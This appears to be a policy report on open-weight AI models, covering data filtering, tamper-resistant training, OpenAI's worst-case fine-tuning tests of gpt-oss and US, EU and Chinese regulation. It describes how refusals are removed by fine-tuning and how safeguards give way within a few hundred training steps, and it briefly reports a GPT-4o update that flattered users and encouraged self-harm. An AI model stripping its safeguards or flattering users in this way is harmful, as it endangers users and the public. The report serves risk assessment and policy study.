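| Answer supplied along with the question | Failed | Held |
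| The first and third tests combined | Failed | Failed |

Ten thousand steps is more than ten times what earlier defences withstood, but it is still a small amount of training. The test used about 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's original training text, and ran for 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues think a real attacker would find it harder to get good text than to pay for computation. The text they used was a fairly harmless stand-in, which, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce.

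A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The model may add little, since a person with that tool could find the same information. But it can still summarise and explain the information, even if it knew nothing about the subject before.

O'Brien and colleagues tested only small, fairly weak models, but later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies, of models with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion weights, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Developers of biological models already use the method. For example, the developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of its training data.

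Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, but a weak filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction, presumably because the remaining text was enough to learn from.

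Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Toxic language is harder to remove this way because a model can produce it without specialized knowledge. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the skills that may be too closely tied to useful ones to filter out, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering therefore looks least promising for hacking, the capability that caused the most alarm in 2026.

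Developers can also train a finished model to resist changes, for example by simulating attempts to modify it and correcting the result. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods held for only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Preventing changes also conflicts with the purpose of open release. Shevlane describes a 2019 technique that makes a model's performance collapse if anyone changes its weights, which would prevent hospitals as well as criminals from adapting it.

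### OpenAI's worst-case tests

If safeguards can't last, a developer can at least test how dangerous a model would be without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars who could fine-tune the model extensively but not build one like it. They removed the trained refusals from the larger version, with about 120 billion weights, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

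For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions. It still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

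OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company released gpt-oss because it was no more dangerous overall than o3 and only slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues may have overstated what gpt-oss added, because they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way. They may also have understated what it could do, because their hacking data included no unknown flaws in real software and they used simple harnesses. People can keep improving the tools around a published model for as long as copies exist, so a worst case measured in August 2025 may not remain the worst case. Even so, the tests were unusually thorough. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

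### Marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with what attackers could already use, and this comparison has become the standard way to argue about open release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk: how much an open-weight model adds to the harm that closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

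1. Specify the threat, including who would do what with the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of how much the open weights add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For fraudulent emails, measuring the risk a new model adds would mean first counting the emails that people already write by hand or with ChatGPT, and checking how many of them spam filters catch. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most studies hadn't done enough of this work to show a marginal risk. They were writing in early 2024 and expected the answer to change as models and defences improved.

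An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets around them. An ordinary o3 user making the same requests would have met refusals and might have lost their account. That choice makes o3 look more useful to criminals than it probably was, and so makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller.

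Small increases can also add up to a large one. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to three points above the best open-weight model on some test of dangerous skills. After ten releases, the score could be 30 points higher even if everyone followed the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. If Z.ai's own figure is right, even a single step in 2026 was large, with the best open-weight score on ExploitBench more than doubling between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

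A mistake with open weights is also permanent. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later if the model proves harmless, but can't take them back once they are published, so waiting has some value even when the expected harm is low.

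Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept this reasoning and conclude that open-weight models need stricter limits than closed ones with the same abilities. Several of them work for Z.ai, which according to The Next Web had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. One of the four factors in their assessment is how well society can withstand an attack, so a model that is too risky to publish today might become acceptable once defenders have used the adaptation buffer to finish their repairs.

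### The case for openness

Privacy is the simplest benefit. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so no patient or customer data goes to the developer. It can also fine-tune the model on confidential records that it could not send to another company. The model also works without an internet connection.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and much of the work on making AI safer depends on them. AISI has a team that does this research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine how missing knowledge shows up inside a network. Open weights also let scientists repeat one another's experiments years later, which they can't do with a hosted model once the company has retired it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require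 its training data.

Open weights also protect users if a supplier suddenly changes or withdraws a hosted model, because a downloaded copy stays as it is. Users can adapt their copy to a language or profession too small to interest a large company, and decide for themselves what it should refuse to discuss. Widespread use of different models may also limit the damage from any single flaw. This advantage shrinks if most of those models descend from a few popular open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues point out, because nobody can make all their users install a fix.

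The economic benefit is probably large but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found little research on open-weight AI specifically and relied on studies of related fields, including one that projected open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

Open weights let defenders inspect a model, adapt it and use it in an emergency without asking permission. Cisco released small open-weight models called Antares in July 2026 to help verified defenders find flaws in their own code. Test teams can also imitate attackers more realistically if they use the same models.

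A delay of several months harms some of these users much more than others. A clinic that wants to keep its records private can usually manage with last year's model, and so can a company that wants a stable product. Safety researchers lose more, because they want to study new behaviour before it reaches millions of people. Defenders who aren't in an early-access programme may lose the most, since they get a model with the new skills only when its weights are public, on the same day as the attackers.

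## Laws and policies on open-weight release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Aspen Digital. The restrictions could work because people could reach both models only through Anthropic and its partners. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while the restrictions were in force, and after that no government could have recalled the model.

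### Where a rule can act

| Point | What a rule can do | What it can still do once people have copied the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limit chip sales, require registration of large training runs | Affect later models only |
| Release | Require tests or permission before publication | Affect later models only |
| Hosting sites | Make sites such as Hugging Face remove a model | Remove the easiest source, but not copies elsewhere |
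| Cloud services | Require checks on customers, forbid selling access to a model | Reach most users of models too large for a home computer |
| Users | Punish harmful use, require disclosure, limit government purchases | Reach companies, and people the police can identify |

Cloud services are the most useful place to regulate a model like Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. But rules on cloud services become much less effective once a model of similar ability fits on one consumer machine. This can happen quickly, as when Qwen3.8-27B reached GLM-5.2's level on one index two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Attackers can also avoid the rules by renting servers in another country.

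California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required cloud companies to monitor their customers' AI development, which raised concerns about surveillance, according to a Carnegie Endowment report (2025). The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Open-source developers objected, and legislators narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's own control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

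A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). A company could obey such an order for a model that runs only on its own servers. If it had published the weights, it could close its own service and stop offering the download, but it could not shut down copies that others had already downloaded.

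### Why a compute threshold covers less each year

Most laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends, while nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has tested it. But the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, probably by a factor of about six a year or more. If a model just above a threshold of H operations has some dangerous skill, then after t years a developer can produce the same skill with

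H / r^t

operations, where r is the yearly factor. For a threshold of 10^25:

| Years later | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

At r = 6, the new model uses a sixth of the threshold amount after one year, so the law no longer applies to it. Even a skill that first took ten times the threshold can be reproduced with less than the threshold amount after ln(10)/ln(6), or about 1.3 years.

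Some training-compute thresholds probably already cover a closed model but miss an open-weight model that nearly matches it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that nearly matched it, took 5.8 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-5 but not K2.5, and the usual American threshold of 10^26 covers neither.

K3's training compute may fall between the two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, and K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time. It would therefore pass the lower threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and the higher one after about 160 trillion. Leading developers train on tens of trillions of tokens.

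Lowering the compute threshold sixfold every year would keep the law covering the same capabilities, but it would soon bring in university projects and small companies. If the threshold stays fixed, more and more models will exceed it, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore picks out developers with big budgets, which is a reasonable way to find whoever reaches a new capability first, but not those who reach it a year later and publish the weights.

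### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for open models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they must still respect copyright and publish the training data summary.

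The exemptions end if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, or change the threshold itself. These powers partly address the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, provided officials notice the model in time.

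Not every open-weight model counts as open source under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict users above a certain size or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot, so it probably doesn't qualify, whereas GLM-5.2's MIT licence does.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025, such as the original DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

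A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code accepts that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release and emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights were already published, this would end the official download but have little other effect.

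### The United States

In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if risks cross them. Officials were to track, among other things, the difference in capability between open and proprietary models.

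This advice was sensible when open models trailed closed ones by a year or more. It is harder to follow now that the gap is four to seven months, because officials have to notice a danger in a closed model, agree that it crosses a threshold and write a rule before an open-weight model catches up.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open release. It let developers choose between open and closed release and directed agencies to support open models, partly because such models might become worldwide standards and so serve American interests.

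Mythos Preview changed the government's approach to closed models. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which companies share certain frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, OpenAI reportedly agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 until CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had cleared it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

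The Next Web reported in the summer that the framework did not yet cover open-source models. If that hasn't changed, Amazon could publish the weights of Ergo in December without the review OpenAI accepted for a model it can switch off. A government worried about irreversible releases would normally review open-weight models before closed ones. The omission makes more sense if the government wanted to review the most capable models first, since those are closed.

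California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety plans as an emerging consensus among regulators.

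Neither California nor New York forbids publishing weights, and their laws would not apply to most of the open-weight models discussed so far. Moonshot's recurring revenue was just over $200 million in May 2026, so even training a model with more than 10^26 operations would probably not have made it a large developer under California's law. Both laws use revenue only to define large developers, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so smaller developers above the compute threshold still have the basic duties.

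### The summer 2026 debate on Chinese models

US officials had considered restricting Chinese open models well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department weighed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. The Chinese news site 观察者网, summarising the same reporting, describes two other plans. One was an executive order allowing American companies to use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. The other was a Commerce Department rule based on its supply-chain powers. Officials circulated a draft of the rule, but colleagues worried about innovation stopped it.

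Moonshot's announcement of K3 on 16 July revived these efforts. The departure of Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who favoured open competition, also helped. Supporters of restrictions stressed cybersecurity. The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official also accused the company of using banned chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Neither accusation bears on whether K3 is dangerous to use, though both could justify punishing Moonshot.

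Opponents of a ban answered that American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and good, and that few strong American open models could replace them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the leading closed laboratories as a duopoly by revenue. A source close to the government told Axios that every three to five months one of those laboratories or its allies proposed banning open models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that critics also said a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, and adds that it would be almost impossible to enforce because anyone can download the files.

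The closed laboratories' motives deserve suspicion, since a ban on open-weight releases would remove their cheapest competitors, but commercial interest doesn't make a safety argument wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models may carry a higher risk but suggested testing all powerful models, including closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That position is less convenient for his company than a ban would be.

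Mozilla, which supports open models, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Officials kept looking for milder measures, and by November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. The plan would apply to firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might discourage large companies from using K3, but it would hardly affect criminals or hobbyists.

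### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Main requirement | Bearing on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety plans and outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | July text treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment |
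| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Would stop publication if "release" includes weights |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testers inside companies, binding safety standards | Could block publication; later enforcement against copies would be difficult |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has the clearest wording on weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits publishing its weights. If a developer first hosts a model and later releases the weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification", and the developer must then publish a new report on the model's abilities and risks. This is a good rule because testing a hosted model with its filters on shows little about what people could do with the weights.

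The same text sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the regulator may raise but not lower, even though its reviews must take better algorithms into account. If trailing developers learn to produce a dangerous capability with 10^25 operations, the regulator can't extend the law to cover them. The heaviest duties also apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would leave out most companies that publish weights.

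The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. A provisional order followed by a final one could delay a release by 135 days, almost as long as the 143 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. After the weights are published, an order can only restrain the developer. The July version would also have overridden California's law, but the revised bill does not.

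The SAFE AI Act would include safety requirements, penalties and emergency powers, but its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention open weights. Hashim and colleagues don't mention them either. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The hardest question is whether that includes an agent that a stranger has fine-tuned and runs at home. If it does, few companies would risk publishing a capable model, but if it doesn't, they could avoid liability by releasing models openly.

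An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was plainer about its scope, defining deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

The timing of the SAFE AI Act may matter more than its wording. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. At the current lag, open-weight developers would catch up to the closed models that existed at passage, and would do so about a year before most of the rules applied.

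### China

The Chinese government supports open release. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, The Next Web reports. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

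There is no clear public sign that Beijing has begun to restrict the publication of weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and Alibaba kept some of its best models closed, but these were company decisions, and Alibaba's has an obvious commercial reason. Still, Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese developer can treat cyber capability as a reason to postpone a release.

Beijing also has reasons to resist American pressure. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts called the reported ban a sign of American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly. Open models have brought Chinese companies users abroad that closed models might not have, and the government would lose some of the resulting influence if it restricted open models.

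### Restricting release above a danger threshold

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as its tested risks allow. Under either approach, officials need enough time to recognise a danger in closed models and apply a limit before an open-weight model poses the same danger. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just to write its basic regulations, longer than GLM-5.3 took to follow Mythos Preview, so the limit would have to be set in advance.

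An American restriction would also have little effect on the best open-weight model available today, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. In early December, it was about three months closer to the closed frontier on the Progress Index than Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. A ban on American companies publishing weights would therefore not have changed how far the world's best open-weight model lagged behind the closed frontier on that index, while a Chinese ban would have nearly doubled the lag. The American ban would have taken Ergo from researchers and small companies, some of whom would have switched to Chinese models.

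A rule against publishing the strongest American models is an important exception, because it would protect the existing delay even if it couldn't lengthen it. Those models are closed by their developers' choice, and a company that published one would reduce the lag to zero at that level of capability.

Export controls on chips give the United States more influence over Chinese releases than a domestic publication rule does, because a developer with less compute takes longer to catch up. But a shortage of chips slows harmless research as much as dangerous work, and smuggling weakens the controls. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it.

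### Requiring tests before release

Testing would delay releases less than a ban, since most models would pass. It can work even when the lag is short, as long as developers wait for the result. The 30 days in the American framework would fit within even the shortest recent lags, but only if the government has enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that CAISI's staff and tools would have to keep pace with every frontier release for a testing requirement to be effective. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

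A country can require tests of any developer that does business there, as the EU does, but it can't stop a company elsewhere from publishing weights without those tests. It can still test the weights after release, as Britain's AISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn defenders about the capabilities attackers now have. The value of these warnings is a strong argument for funding testers, whether or not Congress requires permission for release.

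Tests have to suit the way a model is released. Testers of an open-weight model should remove its refusals and fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This takes longer than testing a hosted service.

### Leaving release free and paying for defence

Aspen Digital argues that restricting American models is less and less useful when open-weight models perform nearly as well, and that the government should instead give defenders models, tools and training. The government has started some of this work. In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, but it has published few details of how the clearinghouse will check and prioritise repairs. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has issued a directive on which flaws civilian agencies should fix first. Aspen Digital wants CISA to add a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with worked examples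 and guidance on checking their output.

Other proposals would encourage American open models directly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recommends a safe harbour for open weights, meaning legal protection for developers that meet set conditions. The paper observes that Chinese models have become the global default. More American open models would give users an alternative, but they wouldn't remove the Chinese ones or make dangerous capabilities rarer.

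Strengthening defences is the approach that one country can best pursue alone, because fixing a hospital network's security flaws makes it safer no matter who releases model weights. This approach works however long the lag between closed and open models, though slow jobs, such as developing vaccines or replacing old industrial equipment, would have to begin years before the weights come out. People who favour it for cyber risks therefore need a separate argument for biology.

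### Seeking agreement with China

Only an agreement between the United States and China would directly address the problem that restrictions in one country don't stop developers in the other from releasing similar models. The two governments could agree to delay publication of models that pass a specified test, for example of building exploits for well-defended software, without restricting weaker models. Both have reason to agree, because each has hospitals and banks to protect and criminals can use Chinese weights against Chinese targets.

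A breach of such an agreement would be easier to detect than a breach of most arms control agreements, because countries can hide warheads or training runs, but a developer can't publish weights secretly. Inspectors would need to check who had leaked a file and whether an unpublished model had really passed the test. However, a breach would be permanent, so punishing it wouldn't restore the delay.

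The lag also has to be long enough for governments to negotiate. If it is four to seven months, talks about a skill that closed models already have would almost certainly finish after open models had it too, so the governments would need to agree on tests for skills that no model has yet. They have little existing agreement to build on. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open weights in 2025, and that year's Paris summit declaration, which neither the United States nor Britain signed, endorsed open-source AI without addressing the most advanced models.

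Even a successful agreement between the United States and China would leave out other countries. In October, Mistral published a model with a trillion weights from France, where EU rules require risk management but don't forbid release. Such developers are further behind for now, so the agreement could still gain some months. The length of the delay would depend on how fast others caught up and whether the two governments could persuade them to join.
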